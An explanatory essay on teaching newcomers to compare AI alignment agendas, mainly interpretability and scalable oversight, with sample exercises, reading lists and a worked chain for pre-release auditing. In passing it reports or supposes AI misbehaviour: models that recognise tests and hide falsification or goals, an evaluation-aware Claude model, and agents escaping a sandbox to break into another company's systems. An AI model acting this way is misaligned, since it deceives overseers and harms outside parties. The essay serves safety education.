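# Exercises for comparing rival AI alignment agendas in introductory courses

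## What these exercises ask and what they are meant to teach

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to try to do what the people in charge of them want. Newcomers often learn about it through a short course, usually free and part-time, with weekly readings and a small discussion group. BlueDot Impact, which runs one such course, says on the course's web page, *Technical AI Safety*, that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022.

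Many of these courses include exercises on whole research agendas. A participant may have to explain how an agenda would reduce the danger from AI, which dangers it addresses, or why it deserves people and money ahead of another. Experienced researchers disagree about all of these questions, and newcomers attempt them after perhaps ten or fifteen hours of reading, nearly all of which the organisers chose.

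An *alignment agenda* is a sustained research programme with its own account of what makes AI dangerous and what work would help. An introductory course can cover only a handful of the more than seventy lines of work listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey from Arb Research. These range from filtering training data to mathematical theories of agency.

A *threat model* is a specific description of how AI could cause serious harm, including who or what acts, by which steps, and under which conditions. "AI might get out of control" is too vague to count. In a small hypothetical example, a company rewards a model for reported revenue, gives it access to the accounts, and discovers a year later that the model learned to falsify the reports.

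A *theory of change*, a term from charity evaluation, is the chain of steps by which a piece of research would reduce risk, together with the assumptions each step depends on. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an introductory essay on the field, argues for sorting alignment research by why its own researchers think it will help. The resulting classes include work that starts from a particular threat model and agendas that start from a plan for building safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). These are awkward to compare because an agenda that started from a plan may not address any single danger.

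### Two example agendas

Training a neural network automatically adjusts a very large set of numbers, so the engineers who build one do not know in detail how it reaches its outputs. Researchers in **mechanistic interpretability** try to find out by looking for features (internal patterns that stand for something, such as a dog's head in a picture) and circuits (connected features that together carry out a computation). They then test their explanation by altering those parts and watching the output. According to the theory of change in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering*, this understanding would let researchers predict how a model will act in untried situations, audit it with confidence, and modify its goals safely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had turned from complete reverse-engineering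 to work that it can check against concrete tasks on today's models. Under the theory of change in the Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), researchers build simple monitoring and control tools now and use them on problems such as detecting hidden goals. Participants can therefore give at least two reasonable answers when asked how interpretability reduces risk, and their choice probably depends on how recent their course readings are.

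**Scalable oversight** addresses a weakness in how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the model for the kind of answer they rate highly. This stops working when raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good, as with a summary of a book they have not read. Researchers in this agenda want to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. They may split a task into pieces small enough to check, or have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, betting that true claims are easier to defend than false ones in the long run. They also study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The Shallow Review's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) gives the theory of change for this last method, which is to find techniques that outperform RLHF, track whether they fail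 as models become more capable, and measure where oversight fails. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and divides this agenda into sub-problems that it works on in parallel.

Interpretability and oversight make a useful pair for an exercise because both respond to the fact that people often cannot tell from a model's answers whether to trust it. Interpretability researchers examine the model's internal workings, while oversight researchers try to improve how its answers are judged.

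### The usual course

The *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* (2022), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, already uses the common format. It sets out eight weeks of material followed by a project. Participants joined a *cohort*, a small group that stays together throughout the course. Each cohort had four to six people, matched by prior knowledge, and met with a facilitator for an hour and a half a week. Before each meeting, participants spent around two hours on the core readings and one written exercise chosen from a short list.

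BlueDot Impact has kept the pattern and made it more intensive. Its current technical course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. In each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight peers for a two-hour video call led by an AI safety expert. By contrast, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the eight-week summer curriculum of a student group at MIT, has no work outside the meetings, so any exercise has to fit inside the session.

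How a class uses a written answer matters as much as the prompt. In most of the activities in BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, which facilitators used for the March 2024 alignment course, participants write alone, talk in pairs, and then talk as a group. In one activity, they vote on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". They have five minutes to vote by gut feeling, ten minutes in pairs to find the underlying beliefs that made them vote differently, and fifteen minutes to talk as a group. This is a sensible way to get from an opinion to the reasons for it, but it leaves little time to weigh an agenda. In a group of eight, each person has less than two minutes to speak during the group discussion, so most of any evaluation has to happen in the earlier writing or in pairs.

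MATS, a research training programme for people who have usually finished an introductory course, introduced exercises like these after having alumni review the work of its summer 2023 scholars. The reviewers found the scholars much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining the theory of change behind them. The exercises, weekly strategy discussions held the following winter, were meant to help scholars choose more useful directions, notice hazards in their own work and discover their blind spots. The organisers expected improvement to come mainly from repeated practice rather than from the discussions, ideally with feedback from a mentor or research peers, but introductory courses have little time for such practice or feedback.

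### Three families of exercise

The simplest family has participants state a theory of change. A prompt for the example agendas might run:

> Choose mechanistic interpretability or scalable oversight. Suppose the research succeeds. What steps would lead from that success to lower risk from AI, and what has to be true for each step to work?

MATS set a version of this for scholars' own projects. It gave them a diagram by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which boxes and arrows connect kinds of work to a good outcome, and asked which boxes their research fed into and which important boxes were missing. The second question is more demanding, since scholars can place a project in the diagram without questioning the diagram itself.

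In the next family participants match dangers to agendas. They can begin at either end, with a danger that needs an answer or an agenda that needs a use:

> An AI system behaves well in every test because it has learned to recognise tests. Once in use, it pursues a different goal. Which agendas would help, and at which step?

MATS also had a related exercise in which scholars compared how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI approach safety and considered whether the companies have different primary threat models.

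The last family asks for an argument that one agenda deserves priority:

> A funder can pay five researchers for two years. Argue that they should work on scalable oversight rather than mechanistic interpretability, or the reverse. Say what would change your mind.

Some organisers let participants pick a side, and others give them an *assigned position* to defend whatever they believe. In the MATS question closest to this one, scholars identify the most important points on which Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic alignment researchers, disagree. They then say how priorities among research programmes should shift depending on who is right. They are looking for *cruxes*, which are claims that would change someone's ranking of the agendas if that person changed their mind about them.

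### From the 2022 curriculum to the 2026 course

These families arrived in introductory courses late and unevenly. Ngo put threat models in week 3, with readings on a sudden "intelligence explosion" and on two slower routes to catastrophe. The techniques followed, with learning from human feedback in week 4, task decomposition and debate in week 5, interpretability in week 6, and agent foundations (mathematical theory about idealised agents) in week 7, alongside AI governance and careers. Ngo did not set the obvious exercise this order suggests, which is to take a catastrophe from week 3 and ask which of the later techniques would have prevented it.

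His curriculum has 26 exercises, counting two in an optional week on machine learning. Twelve come before the techniques and cover neural networks, intelligence, goals and threat models. The other fourteen are in weeks 4 to 7, and nearly all of them deal with a single technique or topic. In one, participants explain what would go wrong if RLHF were used to train an AI to build a castle in Minecraft. In another, they propose a new rule to improve AI debate. In the interpretability week, they design an experiment to find out whether a network trained to drop a detectable trait has merely relearned it in a form that is harder to detect. This work is difficult and worthwhile, and closer to real research than much of what later courses assign. A couple of exercises do call for comparison. For instance, participants explain how imitation learning differs from ordinary language-model training, or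 consider whether one method of learning human preferences solves a particular problem with inferring them. No exercise has participants rank two agendas or say which is more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Ngo makes the comparisons himself, in his commentary. In his notes to week 4 he explains that imitating people gives an AI the fewest incentives to misbehave but is hard to push past human ability, whereas RLHF can reward unexpected good behaviour but also manipulation. Introducing week 5, he judges the decomposition methods less well verified on existing problems than those of week 4 but better justified as methods that might scale. A participant in 2022 could therefore finish the course having read a decent comparison of two groups of techniques without having made one, though participants do need to know what debate and circuits are before comparing them, and eight weeks is not long.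 The closest Ngo came to the third family was an optional project in which participants picked a key belief that would affect their research interests, reviewed the literature on it and wrote up their overall view with the strongest arguments.

By 2026 the balance had shifted. BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* outlines six units. The first four cover the problem, training methods, the detection of dangerous capabilities, and interpretability. The fifth, on minimising harm, ends with a 50-minute item called "Break the kill chain". "Kill chain" is a military term for the sequence of steps an attack needs, any of which a defender might block, so this exercise belongs to the mapping family. Participants can draw on the readings just before it, in BlueDot Impact's *Minimising harm*, which describe four dangers: a coup by a small group with AI, the gradual disempowerment of humanity,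 an engineered pandemic, and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

The sixth unit allots 1 hour 50 minutes to "Choose your focus" and then an hour to writing a one-page plan. Judging by the readings in BlueDot Impact's *Start contributing*, "Choose your focus" is at least as much about careers as about ranking agendas. The main list includes a piece on the talent needs of safety teams and a guide for software engineers who want to contribute within a week, while the research agendas of funders and institutes are optional resources. The course page likewise invites researchers to work out which problems they are "best positioned to work on". An engineer might choose interpretability because teams are hiring and she enjoys taking programs apart, which could be an excellent decision even if she never considers whether interpretability will reduce risk. Someone choosing a career needs to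 consider both personal fit and whether the work will reduce risk, but an exercise that combines the two questions lets students answer the first, which is easier, in place of the second. BlueDot's less technical course may do more to address the second question, since the outline in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* closes its unit on strategies with "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation".

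### Recall, use of a framing, and evaluation

The central question about these exercises is whether they train people to evaluate research directions or mainly have them repeat the framings and arguments that the course supplied. *Evaluation* here means judging a research direction by reasons one can weigh, defend and revise when a premise changes. *Supplied arguments* are those already in the readings, the notes or the facilitator's remarks. Answering the question requires knowing whether someone could do well on the tasks using supplied arguments alone, and whether practice on them makes people better at judging an agenda that the course never mentioned.

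A *framing* is the set of categories, questions and contrasts through which a course presents the field, and it is harder to spot than an argument. The best-known framing in alignment divides the problem into outer alignment, which means specifying a reward that captures what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means getting the model to learn that goal instead of some other goal that happened to earn reward in training.

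Suppose three participants answer the prompt about the AI system that recognises tests. The first writes:

> Mechanistic interpretability would help. It breaks a model down into circuits, which lets us predict how it will act in new situations and audit it for hidden goals.

This answer is correct, but it is recall, because every clause appears in the standard one-sentence theory of change for the agenda. The prompt also asks at which step interpretability would come in, which the standard sentence does not cover and the participant has not said.

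The second writes:

> This is an inner alignment failure because the reward was fine but the model learned a different goal. Scalable oversight improves the reward, so it is a tool for outer alignment. Interpretability looks at what the model learned, so it is the right agenda here, and it applies after training and before release.

This participant has done more, taking a case that may be new to her, sorting it with a tool from the course and drawing the consequence. That is *skilled use of a supplied framing*, and a facilitator would be right to be pleased. But her conclusion comes entirely from the sorting. She says nothing about how well either agenda works, and her answer would be the same if interpretability tools had never found a hidden goal in any model. She also gives no reason to accept the split between inner and outer alignment. MATS did ask scholars whether that framing is useful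 and whether they could invent failures that fall clearly on neither side.

The third writes:

> I would use interpretability to look for hidden goals, and if auditors found one, that would be a good reason to stop the release. I would learn little if they found none, because they have mostly practised on goals that other researchers planted, and a goal that arose by itself may look different. I would change my mind if auditors had a record of finding goals nobody planted, and the models' later behaviour had confirmed those findings.

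This is *evaluation* because the participant makes a judgment, gives a reason that bears on how well the agenda works, and says what evidence would overturn the judgment. She didn't have to be sceptical, since a participant could evaluate interpretability and end up agreeing with every reading on the list. An evaluation can also be wrong. This participant may be underrating what auditors can do, but if so, someone can show her the evidence that she has said would change her mind.

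Courses need exercises in recall, in using a framing, and in evaluation. In the 2024 BlueDot session on interpretability, participants wrote down what they remembered about circuits without looking at the readings. This deliberately applied the finding that people remember material better when they have had to retrieve it. In an earlier session of the same course, they practised using a framing by explaining real cases of misbehaving AI to each other and classifying each one as outer or inner misalignment. Similarly, the learning objectives in MAIA's *Threat Models* are that participants should be able to explain two central concepts and connect technical failures to wider harms. Participants can't judge an agenda without some of this knowledge and practice, but organisers make a mistake when they set a prompt that calls for evaluation and count fluent recall as a success.

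Some prompts make it harder for participants to repeat other people's views instead of working out their own. In *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk*, participants propose a way to avoid catastrophe, then examine it in detail until they understand how it fails. Only their own understanding of its feasibility counts. This rule stops people from citing an authority, though someone who read an argument last week may sincerely regard it as her own. BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, from a governance course, has participants name the two or three uncertainties that, if resolved, would significantly change what they think should be done. Later they ask their discussion group, their friends or an AI model for the strongest argument that their plan is wrong. A participant can still copy the uncertainties from the readings, but this would be harder if the prompt also asked which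 way resolving each one would change her view.

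## Choosing the agendas, the readings and the order of work

The designer of an exercise determines much of the answer by choosing the agendas and the readings. Participants rank only the agendas in the prompt, rely mostly on the evidence in the readings, and seldom learn how the designer chose the agendas or the readings.

### Which agendas to include

In June 2024 BlueDot published a list of research areas that its eight-week alignment course had left out, and in October it reissued the list almost unchanged. The list includes agent foundations, shard theory, developmental interpretability (the study of how a model's internal structure changes during training), cooperative AI (the study of how AI systems behave when they interact) and model organisms of misalignment (deceptive models that researchers build to study). More courses should publish a list like this, because some of the omissions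 affect how participants judge the agendas that remain.

Agent foundations is a good example. BlueDot explains that most of the course dealt with empirical work on today's kind of neural network, and that future systems may not use similar technology. Interpretability tools depend heavily on future systems being similar. If both agendas in an exercise depend on that assumption, participants have no reason to bring it up.

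Leaving out shard theory has a different drawback. Participants would lose a ready-made objection to the split between outer and inner alignment, the framing that introductory courses use most. That split is easiest to apply when there is one goal for designers to specify and the model to learn, but shard theory researchers reject the idea that a trained agent pursues a specified goal. They think many separate influences, or shards, each affect its decisions in certain contexts, much as hunger makes a person stop work for lunch without governing the rest of the day. A participant could think of this objection unaided, but that is a lot to ask a few weeks into the subject. Model organisms could supply evidence for the ranking itself, since BlueDot notes that learning how deception arises would help people decide which safety research to prioritise.

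MAIA, the MIT student group, covers the rest of the field in the last week of its course. According to MAIA's *Research & Careers in Safety*, fellows should finish able to identify the major active agendas and discuss which problems are tractable, neglected or high-impact. That discussion is close to what a comparison exercise should involve. But the same session also covers how to run an empirical project and how to find a career, and most of its six recommended readings are about doing research or writing papers. By then, fellows have spent one week on control and scalable oversight and another on interpretability and evaluations, while an agenda introduced in the last week gets perhaps a few minutes.

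Different agendas can look central in another course. The outline of Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, gives a week each to scalable oversight, safety guarantees such as formal verification, and agency and decision theory. A student there might compare debate with mathematical proof, which a student at MIT would have little occasion to do.

An instructor's contacts also shape a syllabus. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, a Harvard lecturer who also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team acknowledges a conflict of interest. The lecturer finds OpenAI speakers easier to get and knows OpenAI's methods best, and has tried to compensate by inviting speakers from elsewhere. The seven confirmed outside guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. All five organizations either build leading models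 or study and test them, so the guests probably share more assumptions than their different employers would suggest.

A designer can check for omitted agendas by consulting someone else's overview of the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is useful because it starts with risk assessment, including the risk of losing control of AI and the secure infrastructure that evaluators need, before it turns to building safer systems. Few participants will have time to read it, but they can scan the contents page and name one line of work that might be better than both options in the exercise.

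### Whether the options are rivals at all

Some participants will refuse to choose, and they have a respectable argument. When BlueDot redesigned its courses in 2025, after interviewing more than fifty experts, it organised them around *defence in depth*. The idea is familiar from nuclear reactors, which have containment vessels, backup cooling and fail-safes on the control rods, so that one failure does not become a disaster. BlueDot's version for AI has five layers:

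- preventing the training of dangerous models
- detecting dangerous capabilities and actions
- constraining what dangerous systems can do
- building a society that can withstand attacks
- adapting to a world with AGI

Interpretability is in the detection layer, while alignment techniques, which would include scalable oversight, are in the constraint layer. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which is best, because they do different jobs and both are needed.

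People and money are limited. A researcher who spends two years on debate can't spend those years on interpretability. BlueDot accepts that "how thick each one should be" is still open to argument, and a prompt about priorities should focus on that question.

Even if we need both agendas, we still have to decide which one an extra researcher should join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors with interpretability tools miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and overseers who check outputs miss 50 per cent. If the misses are independent, 10 per cent of dangerous models get past both. The extra researcher could cut the auditors' misses to 15 per cent or the overseers' to 40 per cent. Helping the auditors would cut the combined figure to 7.5 per cent, while helping the overseers would cut it to 8. The researcher should therefore join the auditors, even though they already miss fewer models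 and their own miss rate would fall by fewer percentage points.

The result depends heavily on whether the two layers fail independently. If every model that fools the auditors also fools the overseers, 20 per cent get through, and improving oversight does not help until it catches models that the auditors miss. A participant who defends the layered view should have to explain why a model that hides its goals from one layer would not hide them from the other.

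Designers can keep the layers and still ask for a choice by changing "Which agenda is best?" to a question about the next researcher:

> A researcher can start work next month on either pragmatic interpretability or AI debate. She would be equally good at both and will stay with her choice for two years. Which should she choose? Estimate how many people already work on each, say what one more researcher would add, and say what would change your answer. You may answer "neither" if you say what she should work on instead.

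With the original wording, participants judge the whole agenda, which they can do by repeating its theory of change. With the new wording, they have to estimate what one more person would add, which depends on how crowded the agenda is and what its researchers are short of. The new wording also holds personal fit constant. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind picks problems partly by comparative advantage. That is sensible for a team, but it tells a newcomer with different skills little. The "neither" option is for participants who think, for instance, that only preventing dangerous training runs would help. Without it, they would have to argue for something they consider useless.

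### The Shallow Review as a common template

Participants need the same kinds of information about each agenda, or they end up comparing one agenda's goals with another's results. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* can serve as a template. Its entries give a short summary, a theory of change, the general approach, some of the people involved, an estimate of full-time staff and a list of outputs. Some also give a "target case", which indicates how difficult a situation the work is meant for. For example, the entry *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)*, on filters and monitors that surround a finished model, lists the approach as "engineering" and the target as "average case". The entry for pragmatic interpretability lists the approach as "cognitive" and estimates the staff at 30 to 60 people. The estimate for "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting models through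 their outputs, is more than 500. This difference in staffing alone can change participants' answers about where the next researcher should go.

The reviewers also guessed which of a set of standard problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 address corrigibility, the problem that a system with a goal has a reason to resist shutdown or modification. The reviewers describe these problems as the core challenges in one particular view of the field, so their template also frames the comparison. A participant could fairly conclude from these figures that corrigibility is neglected, but someone who rejects that view of the field has no reason to want the gaps filled.

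It is also a weak source of evidence. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, say they are not specialists in almost any of the work, and admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". The review covers work only up to the end of November 2025. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the organisations covered, found that its entry gave invented titles for three real outputs and listed an apparently nonexistent critique with a placeholder link. Designers should open every link they plan to assign. They can assign a few entries instead of the whole review, which Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* lists as a one-hour skim.

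### What to read on each side

For each agenda, participants should read a proponent's best statement, an informed critic, and something from outside the course's summaries. They should also spend roughly equal time on each agenda, which is easy to get wrong. BlueDot's current technical course devotes a whole unit to interpretability, while BlueDot's *More safety techniques* has 25 minutes of main resources, one of which is about whether human feedback can scale to complex tasks. The pieces on debate and weak-to-strong generalisation are all optional. Participants who then prefer interpretability may do so only because they know it better.

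The proponent should be somebody who still believes in the agenda and will make claims that could turn out false. For mechanistic interpretability, a good choice is Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers came to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, called superposition, and that researchers must use a second model to untangle a network before they can study it. Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, but now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, his team estimates that about 90 per cent of the units it examined have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as "one thing",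 so a participant could challenge how his team defines it.

Good critics of an agenda are often people who worked on it and then changed course, as Nanda and his colleagues did. A critic who never took the agenda seriously is less useful, because participants can't tell which of the objections the agenda's researchers have already answered.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a source from beyond the course, sets out what the field has yet to solve. Its authors come from more than a dozen institutions, but it is less independent of the other readings than that suggests. Nanda co-wrote it, and Chughtai later co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field as small as interpretability, but participants should know about it before they count three readings as three independent pieces of evidence.

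### Keeping the readings current

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now puts more effort into research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research that describes how models think at different levels of abstraction. An exercise that still presents full reverse-engineering as Anthropic's main plan is therefore out of date.

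Lindsey's reasons are worth setting as a separate reading because they bear on the agenda in different ways. Several concern urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. AI systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These would be good reasons for the change even if reverse-engineering were going well. But Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and this does count against the older plan. A participant who writes "even Anthropic has given up on this" has confused the reasons of urgency with the evidence against the older plan.

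The translation method shows how quickly an exercise can become outdated. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from those words. If the reconstruction is close, the words must have carried much of the information, although the researchers caution that the training does not directly reward faithful explanations. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they supported these findings with other methods.

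Claude's awareness of being tested is relevant to the reasonable objection that auditors have practised mostly on faults that other researchers planted, because nobody planted that awareness. It is not a hidden goal, so it shouldn't settle the argument, but a participant who had promised to revise her view on such evidence ought to change it a little.

The paper came out on 7 May 2026. In spring, the interpretability week in MAIA's curriculum covered capability evaluations and alignment auditing. By summer, MAIA had replaced these topics with natural language autoencoders, evaluation awareness and the detection of deceptive AI. Few courses will revise that quickly, but they can print a date on the exercise and have each cohort's facilitator spend ten minutes checking whether the named teams still hold the positions in the readings.

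Old readings can stay if participants know they are old. A useful variant pairs *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with the post that Lindsey, one of its co-authors, wrote two years later. Participants then discuss whether the evidence, the urgency or both changed in that time.

### Whether to compare before or after the explanation

Most courses explain the agendas and then ask students to compare them. Some experimental evidence supports having students do part of the comparison first. Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, proposed that novices learn more from a lecture or text if they have already worked through *contrasting cases*, examples that differ in important ways. Novices notice the differences in the cases, then learn from the lecture or text why they matter.

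In the first experiment, undergraduates at Vanderbilt University worked with simplified data from classic studies of memory. Each student graphed the raw results for one group of concepts and read a summary of the results for another. All the students then heard the same one-hour lecture on both groups. A week later, the 21 students who took the tests averaged 93 per cent on true-or-false questions and did about equally well on both groups of concepts. When they also had to predict the results of a new experiment, they relied mainly on the concepts whose data they had analysed themselves, a difference that the true-or-false questions did not show.

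The second experiment, with 18 graduate students, tested whether any demanding homework would have the same effect. On one topic, students analysed the data and then read a chapter about it. On the other, they read the chapter and wrote a summary of two or three pages. They reported spending about the same time on each. Summarising helped surprisingly little. Students who had included a concept in their summary used it in their predictions 26 per cent of the time, while those who had missed the relevant pattern in the data and only read about it afterwards used the concept 44 per cent of the time.

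For the third experiment, Schwartz and Bransford divided 36 second-year students into three groups and gave them all equal time in class:

| What the students did | Share of possible predictions they made |
|---|---|
| Analysed the cases, then heard a lecture | 43.8% |
| Analysed the cases twice, with no lecture | 16.7% |
| Summarised a chapter, then heard a lecture | 14.6% |

Analysis alone did about as badly as two rounds of explanation, so this result does not support dropping the readings and letting participants work everything out for themselves.

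These were small studies on one subject, and Schwartz and Bransford did not test the order that most alignment courses follow, in which students read the text first and analyse the cases second. *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) includes a test of that order in an experiment with 128 adolescents learning physics. Some learned the concepts and formulas and then practised on a set of cases, while the others had to invent formulas from the same cases before hearing the standard ones. Both groups could use the formulas equally well, but Schwartz and his colleagues conclude that telling students first can undermine their grasp of the deeper structure and so leave them unable to apply what they learned to new material. The later studies listed in *Inventive Learning*, a page from the Stanford research group AAALab, all have Schwartz as an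 author, so they extend the original finding without independently confirming it.

A more basic difficulty in applying this work to alignment is that the students who did well had become better at using the lecturer's concepts. That was the aim in psychology, where solid experiments supported the concepts. In an alignment course, it would mean participants had become skilled at using a framing they were given, and those who have absorbed one account of the field more deeply may find it harder to question. Comparing first is therefore a good way to prepare participants for the readings, but the readings still have to disagree with one another. A course could separately test whether the order of the readings also changes which agenda participants prefer.

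The cases should be simple. Schwartz and Bransford's students already knew how a visit to the doctor goes, and the authors suggest simpler contrasts for people with less experience of a subject. For interpretability and oversight, two invented cases are enough:

> In case A, an AI system writes a 300-page audit of a company, with a serious error on page 212. Two accountants have a day to check the audit and miss the error. A second AI system, told to attack the audit, finds it. In case B, the first system writes another audit, and every page is correct. The first system's internal activity suggests that it recognised a test and would have hidden a fraud in a real audit. The second system attacks this audit and finds nothing. What could each checker see? What would you need in order to catch the problem in case B, and how would you know that you had caught it?

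The cases don't name either agenda, so participants have to notice that the fault is on the page in case A but not in case B. When they later read about debate and interpreting a model's internal activity, they will already know a use for each. The last question also prepares them to doubt the interpretability tool, since the only sign of trouble in case B is somebody's interpretation of the model's activity.

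### A two-hour reading list

This list compares mechanistic interpretability with scalable oversight and fits the two hours of preparation that many courses expect. Participants spend the first 15 minutes writing answers to the audit cases. They then take 10 minutes over the Shallow Review's entries on pragmatic interpretability and debate, filling in the same fields for each. The main readings follow, with equal time for both agendas:

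| Purpose | Minutes for each | Mechanistic interpretability | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 20 | Cammarata, opening summary only (the whole essay takes about 65 minutes) | *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, from BlueDot's optional list |
| Doubts | 15 | Lindsey, on the change of priorities | *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, from the same list, read for any task where debate failed to help the judge |
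| Beyond the course's summaries | 10 | Sharkey and colleagues, introduction | Pfau's account of the UK AI Security Institute's work on safety cases |

Participants spend the last 5 minutes searching the contents page of the Singapore Consensus for a line of work that might be a better use of the next researcher than either agenda. They then answer the prompt about that researcher.

The oversight column lacks a piece arguing that the whole approach is mistaken. Judging by their titles, the pieces on BlueDot's list explain the methods or report research on them, and a paper with disappointing results is a poor substitute for such a critique. If a designer finds one, it belongs in the "Doubts" row. Until then, the facilitator should tell participants that the readings include stronger criticism of interpretability than of oversight.

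## Stating an agenda's theory of change and looking for its weak links

Newcomers can usually say what an agenda's researchers do and what good they hope will come of it. They have more trouble with the steps in between, where somebody outside the research team has to pick up the result and act on it. A participant can fill in those steps by writing down five things in order:

1. what the research would produce, described as something one person could hand to another, such as a tool, a test or a training method
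2. who would use it
3. what those people would do that they do not do now
4. which harm would become less likely
5. what has to be true for each step to work

The order matters because each answer narrows the next. A participant who starts with "a better understanding of neural networks" tends to skip straight to the harm, because that has no obvious user. A participant who starts with "a tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain words" can ask who has a model to use it on and the authority to act on what it shows.

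Researchers often work backwards from a goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team starts from ways it could help AGI go well and works back to the problems it would have to solve, such as finding out what caused a particular bad behaviour. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, the goal is to evaluate how well aligned future models are. They narrow this to suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, then look for a *proxy task*, an objective task that lets them measure progress now. A participant who gets stuck working forwards can do the same, starting from the harm and asking who could have stopped it.

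### Interpretability as a check before release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that will keep companies' accounts. During training, the model learned to falsify accounts whenever it expects no audit, and it behaves well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested. Interpretability researchers have built a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short descriptions. The developer's auditors run the tool before release, and if they find signs of falsification, the company holds the model back and retrains it. This makes fraud less likely in the accounts of every company that would have bought the model.

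| Link | What has to be true, if the links above it held | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Researchers build a tool that describes a large model's activity well enough to be useful | 0.9 |
| Use | The auditors run it on the finished model, with time to follow up what they see | 0.6 |
| Detection | The tool shows signs of the falsifying, and the auditors recognise them | 0.7 |
| Decision | The company holds the model back | 0.5 |
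| Repair | Retraining removes the habit instead of hiding it from the tool | 0.8 |

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is a *conditional probability*, the chance that a link holds if all the earlier ones have held. Multiplying them gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.15, so in this example the check would prevent the fraud about 15 times in 100.

A participant should then look for evidence on each link. The output link deserves a high figure because tools of this kind already exist, including one that Anthropic's auditors have used to describe internal activity in words.

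The use link is easy to overrate. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running at the time. That system reads a model's written reasoning, so the incident is not evidence of how well interpretability works, but it is evidence that a company can have a safety tool without switching it on. The outside investigators who came in later had about 1,300 transcripts and no way to query the main model, so they could not have used an interpretability tool on it. However, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into investigating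 real incidents, so at least one developer has people who would use such a tool.

An estimate of 0.7 for detection is generous. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring, many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Nanda, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, does not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or other methods. A participant who finds this convincing might put detection at 0.2 even for today's models, which lowers the product to about 0.04.

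The same participant could also ask whether the chain uses interpretability only to stop releases or also to approve them. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Approving releases is far more demanding because the tool has to find nearly every fault, while a company that uses it only to stop releases needs it to find a fault some of the time. Google DeepMind's team has chosen the easier job, which it calls "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

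One recent piece of evidence supports the decision link. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with the pace of development. A developer can therefore hold models back. But this was a decision about pace, and a company might behave differently when a tool produces an ambiguous warning about one model a week before launch. If the company would release the model whatever the auditors found, even an accurate finding would contribute nothing to this chain. *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* (Hullman) makes the related point that an explanation can at most help someone extract information that bears on a decision.

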